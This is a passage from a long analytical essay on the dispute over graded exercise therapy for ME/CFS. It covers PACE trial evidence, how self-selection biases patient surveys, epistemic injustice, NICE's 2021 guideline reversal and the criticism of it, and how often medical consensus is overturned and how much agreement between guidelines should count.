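Lesser relapses could still be counted as non-serious events, but so could colds and eye infections, and 93% of patients in both the GET and specialist care groups had at least one such event. Dougall and colleagues separately counted the events they attributed to ME/CFS itself, which affected 49% of GET patients and 48% of those given specialist care alone. These similar rates make a large hidden excess of relapses in the GET group less likely, but they don't show whether that group's relapses were longer or worse.

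A second explanation is that patients in the GET group did not exercise much more than before. The researchers counted treatment as adequate if a patient attended at least ten sessions, which 85% of the GET group did. They didn't use activity monitors at the end of the trial to check what patients did at home. Wilshire and colleagues argue that the lack of any gain in fitness suggests activity rose little. Patients can also meet an exercise target by doing less housework or seeing friends less often. The PACE therapists told patients to increase their activity only if it caused no more than mild symptoms. Some patients elsewhere may have had less careful instructions.

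Sharpe and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, similarly suggest that clinics outside the trial may have delivered GET badly, by collaborating too little with patients or raising activity too quickly. The Forward-ME survey gives this some support. Only 48% of its GET patients said a physiotherapist delivered their course, and some had used a local gym or a personal trainer. Among those who knew how many sessions their course involved, the most common answer was six, whereas PACE offered up to 15.

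Both sides therefore accept that GET in ordinary clinics may have been harsher than GET in PACE. This means the harms reported in surveys don't necessarily contradict the trial's safety results, but it also makes those results less useful to patients. A patient deciding whether to accept GET needs to know what the local clinic will do, which can't be learned from the trial.

The patients in PACE also differed from those in the surveys. Only 16% of PACE participants belonged to an ME group, whereas the surveys recruited largely through such groups. The investigators excluded people who had already received one of the trial treatments at a PACE clinic, which would have removed some people GET had harmed. Another 400 people declined to be randomised, and some of them may have been wary of exercise.

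The PACE data give little support to critics' frequent suggestion that the trial found less harm than patient surveys because it also included many people without true ME/CFS, who could exercise safely. In the Forward-ME survey, by contrast, 98.5% of respondents reported post-exertional malaise (PEM). Among PACE patients who met the London criteria for ME, which require fatigue after exertion, 46% had more than four non-serious adverse events, compared with 56% of the other patients. This comparison is imperfect, because it covers all four treatments and the London criteria exclude people with depression, who tended to report more events. But if PEM made patients much more vulnerable to the trial's treatments, we would expect more of these events among patients who met the London criteria.

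### How much could selection inflate the surveys?

People who had a bad experience are more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that GET harmed 231 of the 1,000 patients who had it. If half of the harmed patients answer a survey but only one in ten of the others do, about 115 harmed patients and 77 others respond. About 60% of respondents would then report harm, although the true rate is 23%.

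The general formula is:

true rate = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

Here s is the share of respondents who report harm, and k is how many times likelier harmed patients are to respond. With s = 0.6 and k = 5, the true rate of harm is 0.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 23%. It would be 43% if harmed patients were only twice as likely to respond, and 13% if they were ten times as likely. Nobody has measured k for the GET surveys, so the formula can't correct their results, but it does show that most respondents could easily report harm even if most patients weren't harmed.

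The survey's CBT results offer a rough check on whether selection explains the reports of harm from GET. Forward-ME wanted NICE to drop both therapies, so people harmed by either had a reason to respond. Yet 67% reported worse physical health after GET, compared with 26% after CBT. If both therapies had harmed the same share of patients, selection would have had to favour harmed patients about six times more strongly for GET than for CBT. That is possible, since GET was the more notorious treatment, but it seems unlikely that selection alone explains the gap.

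The calculation also assumes that everyone who reported harm was right about the cause. ME/CFS fluctuates, and some people get worse whatever treatment they have. In PACE, physical function declined in 18% of the patients who had specialist care alone. If 23% of patients got worse with GET and 18% would have got worse without it, GET would have made about five in every hundred patients worse. The two figures measure different things, so this is again only an illustration. Even so, that much harm would matter for a treatment that helped only about 15 in a hundred by PACE's published measure.

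Other errors are harder to quantify. Some of the Forward-ME respondents were recalling treatment from more than ten years earlier, and their later health may have affected how they remembered it. Geraghty and colleagues note that people who have recovered are unlikely to answer such a survey. On the other hand, Forward-ME could not accept paper responses, so it probably missed some of the most severely ill patients, including some whom GET may have made that ill.

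### Do doctors disbelieve these patients unfairly?

Some philosophers see the dispute as a question of justice as well as statistics. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her examples is the white jury in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* that refuses to believe a black defendant. Such injustice wrongs the speaker as a source of knowledge, and the hearers lose information they needed.

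Charlotte Blease, Havi Carel and Keith Geraghty applied this idea to ME/CFS in a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They cited research in which many doctors doubted the illness was real and patients described being treated with suspicion. They argued that patients are therefore especially vulnerable to testimonial injustice in consultations, often from doctors who mean no harm. Such complaints continue. Langford (2026), in *British Psychological Society ME/CFS Guidelines*, reports that patients surveyed for a forthcoming guideline want psychologists to believe them, and lists disbelief and dismissal among the experiences that can affect their mental health.

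The theory that patients come to fear activity gives this argument some force. A therapist who accepts the theory may hear "this exercise is making me ill" as an example of the fear the treatment is supposed to correct. Even a true report of harm then can't count against the theory, and that would be a mistake in reasoning whether or not the therapist was prejudiced.

But by Fricker's definition, doubting a report is unjust only if the doubt comes from prejudice. A survey of volunteers is weak evidence of how common an outcome is, whoever fills it in, and a researcher who would be just as cautious about a survey of satisfied patients is not wronging the dissatisfied ones. In 2020 the philosopher Eleanor Byrne warned of a tension in ME/CFS between protecting patients from epistemic injustice and trying to understand a complicated illness. If a clinician, out of respect, accepts every explanation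 a patient offers, the patient may miss out on help that a different explanation would have suggested.

Patients' reports also conflict. PACE's main results were themselves reports from patients, and 41% of those given GET said their overall health was much better. Critics discount these ratings because the patients had been told to expect improvement. Defenders discount the surveys because the respondents may have expected harm or had a grievance. Both sides have identified a real source of bias, but neither can treat patients' reports as decisive only when they support its own view. Doctors may have been unjust in not listening to patients more carefully, but that would not establish that GET caused the harm patients reported.

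### When should testimony change a doctor's mind?

A report of harm deserves weight to the extent that patients would be more likely to make it if the treatment were harmful than if it were harmless. This principle leads to four tests.

Reports of harm are stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose each report is twice as likely if graded exercise therapy (GET) is harmful as if it is not. Ten independent reports would together be about 1,000 times as likely (2^10). If all ten people are repeating one story they read online, the figure stays close to two. There are thousands of reports of harm from GET, from several countries, but many of the patients belonged to groups that had warned against the treatment for years. A relapse in someone who started GET with enthusiasm is better evidence of harm than a relapse in someone who expected one, and the survey totals count both together.

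Patients' reports deserve more weight when they describe a specific pattern that one theory predicts and the other doesn't. "I felt worse" fits almost any theory, but a crash that comes a day after exercise and does not become milder with continued training fits the disease theory much better than simple lack of fitness. Laboratory studies give the reports some outside support. Wilshire and colleagues cite exercise tests in which patients performed abnormally 24 hours after exertion, while inactive healthy people did not. Geraghty and colleagues cite a review of seven studies in which exercise increased patients' fatigue, particularly after four hours or more.

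A patient's report is stronger evidence of harm if symptoms get worse after an increase in activity, ease when the patient cuts back, and return when the patient tries again. Drug safety researchers look for the same sequence when they suspect a side effect. One Forward-ME respondent got worse with GET and became somewhat more stable with pacing. But asking people how ill they were before and after a course of GET can't show how many had this pattern of symptoms, or how many were already declining when they started.

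Patients' reports of harm deserve more weight when there is a plausible reason why trials would miss the harm. Without one, a large trial that finds no harm should usually outweigh reports that patients volunteer. There are several such reasons for GET, including the trials' strict definitions of serious harm, the exclusion of housebound patients and the lack of any check on how much people exercised. Routine monitoring didn't help either, because doctors and patients had no formal system for reporting adverse reactions to treatments of this kind, as the letter *Graded exercise for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* notes.

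The GET reports do well on the second and fourth tests but only partly pass the first. The surveys contain individual accounts of timing but no reliable totals. This evidence was enough to justify warning patients, stopping the programme when someone relapsed, and studying the harms properly, but not to conclude that GET harms most people who try it. The tests are also useful because some medical scares have shown that reports of harm can be sincere and numerous but still wrong.

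### Getting worse and knowing why

Patients are usually the best judges of whether they got worse. A person who could walk to the shops in March and can't leave the house in June knows that something has changed, and a normal blood test doesn't disprove that. Patients are less able to say why, because neither they nor a doctor who saw them decline during GET can observe what would have happened without it. To find out, researchers need a comparison group, or at least a patient whose symptoms repeatedly worsen during treatment and ease when it stops.

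The surveys blurred this distinction. Forward-ME asked whether symptoms had worsened "because of the treatment", and 81% of the GET patients said yes. Answering that question requires both an observation and a causal judgement. The question about severity before and after treatment is closer to what patients can know directly. By that measure, the share of respondents with severe illness rose by 22 percentage points with GET and by 8 points with CBT. Selection and faulty memory could still bias the 14-point difference, but it doesn't depend on patients being right about the cause.

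The same distinction applies to the illness as a whole. The patients in Langford's survey also said that the new guideline must recognise ME/CFS as a biological illness that psychological methods can't cure. They may well be right, but while their experience can establish that a therapy left them exhausted, it can't establish this by itself. A psychologist can fully accept their account of exhaustion and still look to laboratory research for the cause of the illness.

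Patients' reports of benefit need the same care as their reports of harm. In the surveys that Geraghty and colleagues pooled, 82% of patients said that pacing helped them. In the PACE trial, pacing did no better than specialist care alone, though the therapists used a version created for the trial, which may differ from what patients do for themselves. Sanal-Hayes and colleagues found 17 studies of pacing, of which 11 reported benefits, four no effect and two harm. They judged the evidence too weak to guide treatment. Patients can reliably report that they feel better since they began pacing, but some might have improved without it.

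## Why did NICE reverse its advice in 2021, and is the question settled?

NICE reversed its advice because its committee had little confidence in the trials that supported GET and many patients had reported that it made them worse. The committee judged the existing trials by stricter standards; no new trial had shown that GET fails. Researchers still argue about whether those standards were fair. The decision to stop recommending GET is defensible, but it doesn't settle whether graded exercise helps some patients. Reviews published since 2021 still report a benefit, based largely on the kind of unblinded trials NICE distrusted.

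### What the guideline forbids and what it allows

NICE's 2021 guideline, *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, tells clinicians not to offer any exercise therapy as a cure. They should also not offer general programmes designed for healthy people or for other illnesses, programmes that increase activity by fixed increments, such as GET, or programmes based on the deconditioning model. Nor should they simply tell patients to go to the gym or exercise more.

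Patients can still exercise as part of their care if they want to, or if they feel ready to do more than daily life requires. A physiotherapist from a specialist ME/CFS team must oversee the programme. The physiotherapist and patient find a level of activity that doesn't worsen symptoms, and the patient starts below it, stays there for a while and then adjusts up or down. Clinicians must first explain that such programmes have made some people worse, made no difference to some and helped others.

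The 2021 guideline's approach looks a lot like GET as the PACE team describes it, but patients start at a lower level and respond differently to a setback. A patient who can manage a ten-minute walk might start GET at ten minutes and then go up to twelve. If symptoms rose, the patient would stay at twelve until they settled. Under the guideline, the same patient might start at seven minutes. If symptoms flared after an increase, the patient would cut back until symptoms were stable and then set a new baseline.

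NICE kept CBT but changed its purpose. Therapists may offer it to help people manage symptoms and cope with the distress of a long illness, but not as a cure. They should not assume that "abnormal" beliefs cause the illness. The main advice is now energy management, a form of pacing that covers mental and social as well as physical activity. The plan never increases activity automatically, and NICE warns that any increase in tolerance can take months or years.

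### How the committee rated the trials

The evidence review by NICE covered 55 studies of treatments other than drugs. It gave these ratings for adults:

| Treatment | Randomised trials | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GET | 12 | Low to very low |
| CBT | 15 | Low to very low |
| Self-management, including pacing | 4 | Moderate to very low |
| Dietary supplements | 8 | Low to very low |

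The reviewers lowered the ratings for three main reasons. Patients knew which treatment they were getting and mostly rated their own results. Most trials used definitions of the illness that don't require post-exertional malaise (PEM), so some participants may have had a different illness. And most comparisons relied on a single trial, often a small one, which made the estimates imprecise. A rating that drops one level for each of these faults falls from high to very low.

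For GET compared with usual care, the committee read the results like this:

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Benefit at 12 weeks, no important difference at 134 weeks |
| Overall change, rated by patients | Benefit at 12 to 42 weeks, no important difference at 134 weeks |
| Activity, from a questionnaire | Benefit |
| Physical function, quality of life, pain, sleep, mood, work and social life | No important difference |
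| Exercise tests | Benefit on one breathing measure, no important difference in walking distance, oxygen use or power |
| Adverse events | No important difference |

The committee concluded that there was "no clear picture of benefit". It suggested that the early gains might have come from patients learning to manage their energy better, and then faded.

After consulting on a draft, the committee checked what share of patients in each trial had PEM, and counted a trial as directly relevant only if at least 95% did. Among the trials comparing GET with usual care, only GETSET met this threshold. This 2017 trial tested graded exercise as guided self-help, and patients who received it reported less fatigue and better overall health than those given usual care. This result counts against the view that GET appears to work only because trials included people without true ME/CFS.

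GETSET also has weaknesses. In *The Updated NICE Guidance Exposed the Serious Flaws*, Vink and Vink-Niese (2022), two long-standing critics of these therapies, note that all its outcomes were self-rated and that, according to the physiotherapists, only 42% of patients followed the programme completely or very well. They add that 14% of patients rated their illness as clearly better with the programme and 6% without it, which means treating about 12 people for one to benefit. NICE's check on PEM changed none of its overall ratings.

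### Why GET went and CBT stayed

NICE rejected GET but kept CBT mainly because of the evidence of harm. The low ratings can't explain why it treated the two therapies differently, because the CBT trials got the same ratings. Most comparisons of CBT with usual care in adults also showed no important difference.

The committee turned to 26 qualitative sources, half from database searches and half from a call for evidence. In interviews and written answers, adults who had tried graded exercise therapy described cycles of pushing themselves and then crashing, pressure to ignore their symptoms, and therapists who blamed them when they didn't improve. Some described benefits, such as a better understanding of the illness. Most of the children and teenagers liked the exercise, although some had setbacks.

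The committee was not especially lenient towards this evidence. When it applied the PEM check to the qualitative studies, its confidence in the reports that GET worsened symptoms fell from moderate to low. But it also said members should not disregard low-confidence findings that matched their own experience. That risks counting the same experience twice, once as evidence and again as a reason to trust weak studies with similar findings.

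The committee acknowledged that the trials had found no harm, but noted that the trials had rarely reported on harms. NICE's *Rationale and impact* gives patients' accounts and the committee's own experience as the reasons for requiring specialist supervision of any exercise. The decision on GET was therefore a precaution, made without a reliable estimate of how many people the treatment harms.

### Resignations and a pause

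In 2017, an internal review found no new evidence that justified a revision, and NICE announced that it would keep its 2007 guideline. It reversed that decision in September, according to the patient-run wiki MEpedia's *NICE guidelines*, and began appointing a new committee of professionals and lay members in 2018.

Three clinicians on the committee resigned before the guideline came out. In August 2021, NICE paused publication. It said that it had followed its usual methods but needed to talk to professional and patient groups "so that the guideline is supported". The guideline it published in October kept the ban on fixed increments.

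Four medical royal colleges, which represent doctors in different specialties, objected that the GET described in the guideline was not what NHS clinics provided under that name. They said the clinics' programmes were personalised and paced, had helped many patients and should continue. Alastair Miller, a consultant physician and former chair of the British Association for CFS/ME (BACME), which represents professionals in the specialist services, made much the same complaint to The Independent. But the ME Association's *NICE Guideline on ME/CFS* (2021) reports that BACME itself supported the guideline, so the specialists were not united against it.

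If the colleges were right about their clinics, much of what they defended may still be allowed under another name. But the disagreement is about more than the name, because the guideline also rules out any programme, even a flexible one, based on the deconditioning model, which many of the colleges' members still thought useful.

### Which results count, and from which patients

Peter White and co-authors listed eight faults in NICE's work in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*. Barry, Kelley and colleagues replied in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* (2024) that the critics had misread the guideline or the process behind it. Neither side is neutral. White and several co-authors worked on PACE or other trials of these therapies. Peter Barry chaired the NICE committee, another author was its vice-chair, and the other two work for NICE.

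The critics' best objection is that NICE ignored PACE's one-year results, which the trial was designed to produce. NICE used only the latest follow-up from each trial. For PACE's main outcomes that was at two and a half years, by which time 44% of patients had received a further course of one of the trial therapies. Barry and colleagues answer that NICE set the rule before looking at the evidence, and that a long-term illness calls for long-term results. They add that exploratory analyses in two major trials suggested later treatment did not explain the lack of lasting benefit.

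That reply addresses any suspicion that NICE chose the time point to suit its conclusion. It doesn't justify leaving out the one-year results, since NICE could have reported both. Including them would have made GET look better, but the certainty of the evidence would probably have stayed low because patients weren't blinded at either point.

The critics also object that NICE made PEM a compulsory symptom and then downgraded nearly thirty years of trials for not requiring it. They call the 95% threshold arbitrary. They cite an analysis of eight CBT trials that found CBT worked no differently in the roughly 85% of patients who had PEM than in the rest. In the only study NICE found of how well PEM identifies the illness, it picked out half of the people with the illness (a sensitivity of 0.50) and wrongly picked out 43% of those without it (a specificity of 0.57).

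Barry and colleagues reply that the definition was a slightly modified version of the US Institute of Medicine's criteria, and that other established criteria also require PEM. NICE downgraded the evidence from the older trials but didn't exclude it. Barry and colleagues also cite a study of over 6,000 people in which 85% of those who met the Oxford criteria were healthy people with mild fatigue. That figure is weak evidence about PACE, because PACE recruited disabled patients from specialist clinics.

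NICE had good reason to want trials in patients with PEM, but the GETSET result and the CBT analysis suggest that patients with PEM still report a benefit. The issue also affected the ratings less than the critics imply. NICE treated it as "serious", which in GRADE normally lowers a rating by one level, so without it a result would typically have moved from very low to low, or from low to moderate.

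### Self-rated fatigue and the use of GRADE

White and his co-authors find it inconsistent to diagnose an illness by its symptoms and then distrust trials that measure those symptoms. They compare this to playing down pain in a trial for chronic pain. Barry and colleagues reply that NICE listed fatigue among the most important outcomes, and lowered a trial's rating only when patients both rated their own fatigue and knew which treatment they were getting. NICE did not lower the ratings of blinded trials for measuring fatigue.

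NICE is right on this point, because a patient who describes fatigue to get a diagnosis has not just spent months with a therapist who expects the fatigue to improve. It is less certain how much such treatment biases patients' reports. The critics cite a study of 142 Cochrane meta-analyses, which concluded that concerns about unblinded trials may have been exaggerated. Vink and Vink-Niese cite another project, which found that lack of blinding inflated effects by 13% on average. They also describe a GET trial in which patients' ratings of their physical function rose by 30% while their performance on an exercise test fell by 15%.

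The critics make a fairer point about CBT. NICE now recommends it partly to relieve distress, but the critics know of no CBT trial for this illness with that as its main aim.

The critics say that, in applying GRADE, NICE split the evidence into so many small comparisons that each was bound to look uncertain. They quote some of the method's originators, who called the review "a disastrous misapplication of GRADE methodology". Co-author Paul Garner, an expert in evidence synthesis, said in King's College London's *Researchers produce systematic critique of 2021 NICE guideline on CFS and ME* that NICE's errors had led to guidance that could harm patients.

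Barry and colleagues respond that NICE included every study that met its criteria, had the review checked externally, and reached ratings consistent with other reviews, including Cochrane's. NICE's committee thought the treatments and comparison groups were too different to combine. That is a reasonable judgement, but splitting similar trials loses some of the precision that pooling would give. The comparison with Cochrane is only partly right, because Cochrane concluded that exercise "probably" reduces fatigue, a word it normally uses for moderate certainty.

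### Harm, and what GET actually is

White and his co-authors accuse NICE of reversing the usual ranking of evidence by preferring surveys and interviews to trials. They point to a meta-analysis of ten GET trials, which found that patients given GET were no more likely to withdraw from treatment or to rate their health as worse, although more of them dropped out of follow-up (11% against 7%). Vink and Vink-Niese object that the analysis ignored patients who said they were "a little worse", and that White, one of its two authors, had led three of the ten trials.

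Barry and colleagues write that the committee had to weigh contested evidence of limited, short-term benefit against "considerable, but methodologically low-quality evidence of patient harm." A committee can reasonably give more weight to weak evidence of serious harm than to weak evidence of modest benefit. But the critics are right that interviews can't show whether GET raises patients' risk of getting worse.

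They also say they found no GET trial with fixed increments. The 2007 NICE guideline suggested increases of up to 20%, but only once a patient could sustain the current level. Barry and colleagues quote the PACE therapists' manual, which told therapists to negotiate goals and then "add 20% duration, up to 30 min". Patients whose symptoms got worse were encouraged to stay at the same level and told that "hurt does not equal harm".

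Both descriptions can be true of the same programme, because the size of each step was largely set in advance while its timing depended on the patient. NICE's definition also fits some trials badly. In one small Australian trial that NICE classed as GET, patients increased their exercise by 10% only after three sessions without a rise in symptoms, and did easier exercise if symptoms rose. NICE said its definition reflected the trials it reviewed, but this trial was closer to what the guideline now allows than to that definition.

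### Pain and pacing

About six months before the ME/CFS guideline, NICE had recommended exercise for chronic primary pain, a category that includes fibromyalgia. White and his co-authors say this leaves doctors with contradictory advice for patients who have both conditions. Barry and colleagues reply that people with ME/CFS make up less than 1% of those with chronic pain, and that exercise can trigger PEM in them. That is a good reason for separate advice, but it leaves open which guideline a doctor should follow when a patient has both.

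The last objection is that NICE replaced GET and CBT with energy management, which has even less evidence. The version of pacing tested in PACE did no better than specialist care alone. Barry and colleagues accept that evidence is lacking, but say that energy management, unlike GET, shows "no signal of harm or deterioration".

This goes too far. NICE's own evidence review recorded more serious adverse events in PACE's pacing group. The committee had reasons to discount them, since the events could have had any cause, the evidence was of very low quality, and some members doubted that the therapy was true pacing. These cautions are sensible, but defenders of GET could raise similar ones about reports of harm from it. The better argument for energy management is that patients control it and can stop whenever they like.

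### Cochrane's review stands still

NICE left Cochrane's exercise review out of its analysis. The review had pooled every type of exercise and every "passive" comparison group, and had not covered outcomes such as activity levels and return to work. NICE separately checked which of the review's trials met its own criteria.

Cochrane's amended review of October 2019 still covered only eight trials. Its search for studies stopped at May 2014, so it left out GETSET. It also described the effect of exercise on serious adverse reactions as uncertain. The version that Cochrane reissued in December 2024, after dropping its promised update, has the same gaps.

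Critics who want Cochrane to withdraw the review have a strong case that its 2024 date misleads readers, but that alone doesn't show the conclusion is wrong. Adding GETSET might have strengthened the finding on fatigue. A prominent warning would address the misleading date. According to Vink and Vink-Niese, Cochrane already has one on its 2008 review of CBT for the same illness, stating that the review is out of date and that clinicians should not base decisions on it.

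### What other bodies and newer reviews conclude

Other bodies also doubted the older trials. In 2016, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommended retiring the Oxford criteria, which PACE used, because they risked including people with other illnesses or with fatigue that would clear up by itself. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives clinicians the Institute of Medicine's definition, which requires PEM. Barry and colleagues say that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) took a similar approach to the definition in its review. But Australia's RACGP still recommends graded exercise.

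White and his co-authors list ten reviews published since 2007 and say that every one found improvements with CBT or GET. The list omits a 2019 systematic review by Ahmed and colleagues, cited by Vink and Vink-Niese, which concluded that flaws and bias in the trials left the claims for both therapies unsupported. The favourable reviews also overlap heavily, so they fall far short of ten independent confirmations. For example, almost all the studies in a 2011 meta-analysis also appear in Cochrane's reviews of CBT and exercise.

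Chou and colleagues (2022) wrote the most useful review on the critics' list, covering 22 trials. They found small to moderate average benefits from CBT and exercise, but rated the strength of the evidence as low. They also found limited reporting of harms and too little evidence in patients diagnosed by current definitions. They were a separate team from NICE's, yet had about as little confidence in the benefits. This suggests that NICE's low ratings were not as unusual as its critics claim, and that the main disagreement is over what to recommend when the evidence is this weak.

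A 2026 meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues, which pooled 17 trials with 1,944 patients, also reports a benefit. But pooling can't remove a bias that the trials share, so the result may only be a more precise estimate of an inflated effect.

### What was overturned

NICE overturned its recommendation, rejected the idea that GET or CBT can cure the illness, and lowered its certainty about their benefits. But it did not show that GET has no benefit. Its own tables still include an improvement in fatigue at 12 weeks.

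NICE also did not establish that GET harms most patients. The guideline's advice to patients is that exercise programmes make some people worse and help others. Vink and Vink-Niese write that NICE found GET harmful, and White and his co-authors write that NICE found it unsafe. Both summaries are stronger than that advice.

Important information emerged after 2007, but the change doesn't fit the usual pattern of a medical reversal, in which a newer and better study contradicts an established practice. Vink and Vink-Niese describe three Dutch CBT trials in which patients wore activity monitors. The original reports called CBT effective, but the monitor results, published only in 2010, showed no increase in activity. Two of those reports had appeared before the 2007 guideline, so NICE had judged them without knowing about the monitors. The PACE data released in 2016 also changed how that trial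 looked, though they came from the same patients.

A guideline body can reasonably withdraw a treatment without proof that it fails. Suppose GET gives 10 in every 100 patients a moderate improvement for a year and leaves 2 in 100 housebound. Offering it to everyone would do more good than harm only if becoming housebound were less than five times as bad as the improvement was good. Most people would probably say it is worse than that. But if GET leaves nobody housebound, withdrawing it deprives 10 in every 100 patients of an improvement without protecting anyone. The trials and surveys don't establish the real numbers, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the evidence justifies withdrawing GET.

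A better trial could narrow that disagreement. It would need to enrol patients with PEM, record relapses as they happen, use activity monitors throughout, and compare GET with the flexible programme that NICE now allows.

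## How often is medical consensus overturned, and can it be seen coming?

When leading journals publish trials of medical practices already in use, between 13% and 40% of those practices turn out to be no better than a lesser treatment. Nobody knows the failure rate for medicine as a whole, because researchers don't choose which practices to test at random. Agreement between guidelines is weaker evidence when they rely on the same trials. The case for GET had visible weaknesses about ten years before NICE stopped recommending it, but little evidence shows that such weaknesses predict which recommendations will be overturned. They are a reason to be less confident in a recommendation, but seldom enough to justify believing the opposite.

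### Counting reversals

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 (40%), the practice did no better than a lesser therapy, a result it called a reversal. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

Two of the same researchers and new colleagues then extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and to later years of the first journal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) listed 396 reversals. One reversed practice was using thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, which national guidelines recommended. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings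 and 10.5% of those without got a clot, while skin problems and other adverse events were more common with stockings (5% against 1%). A third count, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, covers cancer trials from 2009 to 2018.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles or trials counted | 1,344 | 3,017 | 1,542 |
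| Tests of established practices | 363 | 1,644 | 495 |
| Reversals | 146 | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of all counted | 11% | 13% | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of established practices tested | 40% | 24% | 13% |

The first two counts found similar shares of reversals overall, but different shares among trials of established practices. This is mainly because Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed more than half of their trials as tests of established practice, while Prasad and colleagues classed about a quarter that way. The reversal rate for established practices therefore depends heavily on how a study defines "established". Herrera-Perez and colleagues included any practice with documented use outside research, even if few doctors had adopted it.

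How often consensus is overturned also depends on what counts as failure. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal, even when the result left room for a real benefit. In one of their examples, a trial of annual mammography for women in their forties, screened women had a 17% lower death rate from breast cancer, with a margin of error running from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. That result leaves open whether screening prevents deaths from breast cancer. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no systematic review. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used 395 of the listed practices to test language models and labelled all of them false, which is a stronger claim than the list supports.

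None of these counts would have detected the reversal on GET. Herrera-Perez and colleagues accepted the trial authors' judgment of whether each result was positive, so PACE (*The Lancet*, 2011) would count as a success for an established treatment. Their method misses cases where the quality of the old trials is in dispute. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) separates contradicted practices from unproven ones, and after 2021 GET fits better among the unproven.

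### Why 40% is not the rate for all of medicine

Trials of established practices are expensive, and researchers have most reason to run one when they already doubt the practice. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them don't work. If researchers test the 50 that look most doubtful and find that 20 fail, the reversal rate among tested practices is 40%, but only 10% of all 1,000 fail. Journals may widen this gap by favouring surprising results. Some treatments work so plainly that no one will run the trial, because no ethics committee would, for example, let researchers withhold insulin from people with type 1 diabetes.

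Guidelines reverse much less often. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive versions of 129 guidelines from 1990 to 2019 and found 11 reversals among their many recommendations. It counted a change as a reversal only if the newer version advised against a practice without replacing it, so NICE's change on GET might not qualify, since NICE recommended energy management instead.

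Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American cardiology guidelines to the next version. The guideline bodies kept 80%, weakened or reversed 9%, and dropped 11% without comment.

These low rates don't prove that the advice is right, because a recommendation can survive when nobody has tested it. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 76 cardiology guidelines issued between 2013 and 2024, in which only 14% of recommendations had the best grade of evidence and 46% had the lowest, which includes expert opinion. Gholami and colleagues add that specialist societies can be slow to accept evidence against their own practices. The trial-based figures probably overstate how often consensus is wrong, and the guideline figures probably understate it,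 by unknown amounts.

### How much does agreement tell us?

A patient who looked up GET in 2015 would have found both NICE and the RACGP recommending it. The more likely the two bodies were to make the same mistakes, the less the second recommendation should have added to the patient's confidence.

Suppose n equally accurate panels each estimate how well a treatment works, and r is the average correlation between their errors. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of fully independent ones:

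effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of n correlated estimates has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n, and the average of m independent ones has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

| Number of guidelines | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
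| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Twenty guidelines correlated at 0.5 count as about two independent guidelines, and another eighty add almost nothing. The effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between guidelines, no matter how many there are.

Nobody has measured r for the guidelines on GET, but the correlation would come from errors in the trials that all the panels rely on. If unblinded patients overrated GET, for example, a tenth guideline citing the same trials would repeat the overestimate. Each panel can also misread the evidence in its own way, but those errors partly cancel out.

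Panels do exercise some judgement of their own. McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007) point out in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* that guideline bodies often disagree even when they cite the same trials. Agreement between them is therefore some evidence that they have read the trials correctly, but little evidence that the trials were sound.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes the same point with probabilities. When one expert believes a claim and a second agrees, the agreement adds evidence only if the second expert would have been more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Disciples who repeat whatever their teacher believes fail this condition, however many of them there are. Goldman says the second expert can meet it by gathering separate evidence, or by examining the first expert's reasons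 critically enough to have a chance of finding a mistake.

In the GET dispute, a guideline panel that only reads the published papers is a weak check on their findings. Wilshire and colleagues' reanalysis of the PACE data was a stronger check because it could have confirmed the published recovery rates but did not. GETSET supplied new data, but it also relied on self-ratings, so it could have repeated the older trials' main error.

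Dissent should likewise count for less when its sources are not independent. Ten articles that cite the same reanalysis of PACE amount to little more than one objection, and 15,000 signatures on a petition about a Cochrane review should not be counted as 15,000 assessments of it. Asking three chatbots instead of one also adds little if all three were trained on the same papers.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

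Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, qualified third parties' assessments of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An AI advisor can use all of these to some extent, and can use some of them better than a patient can.

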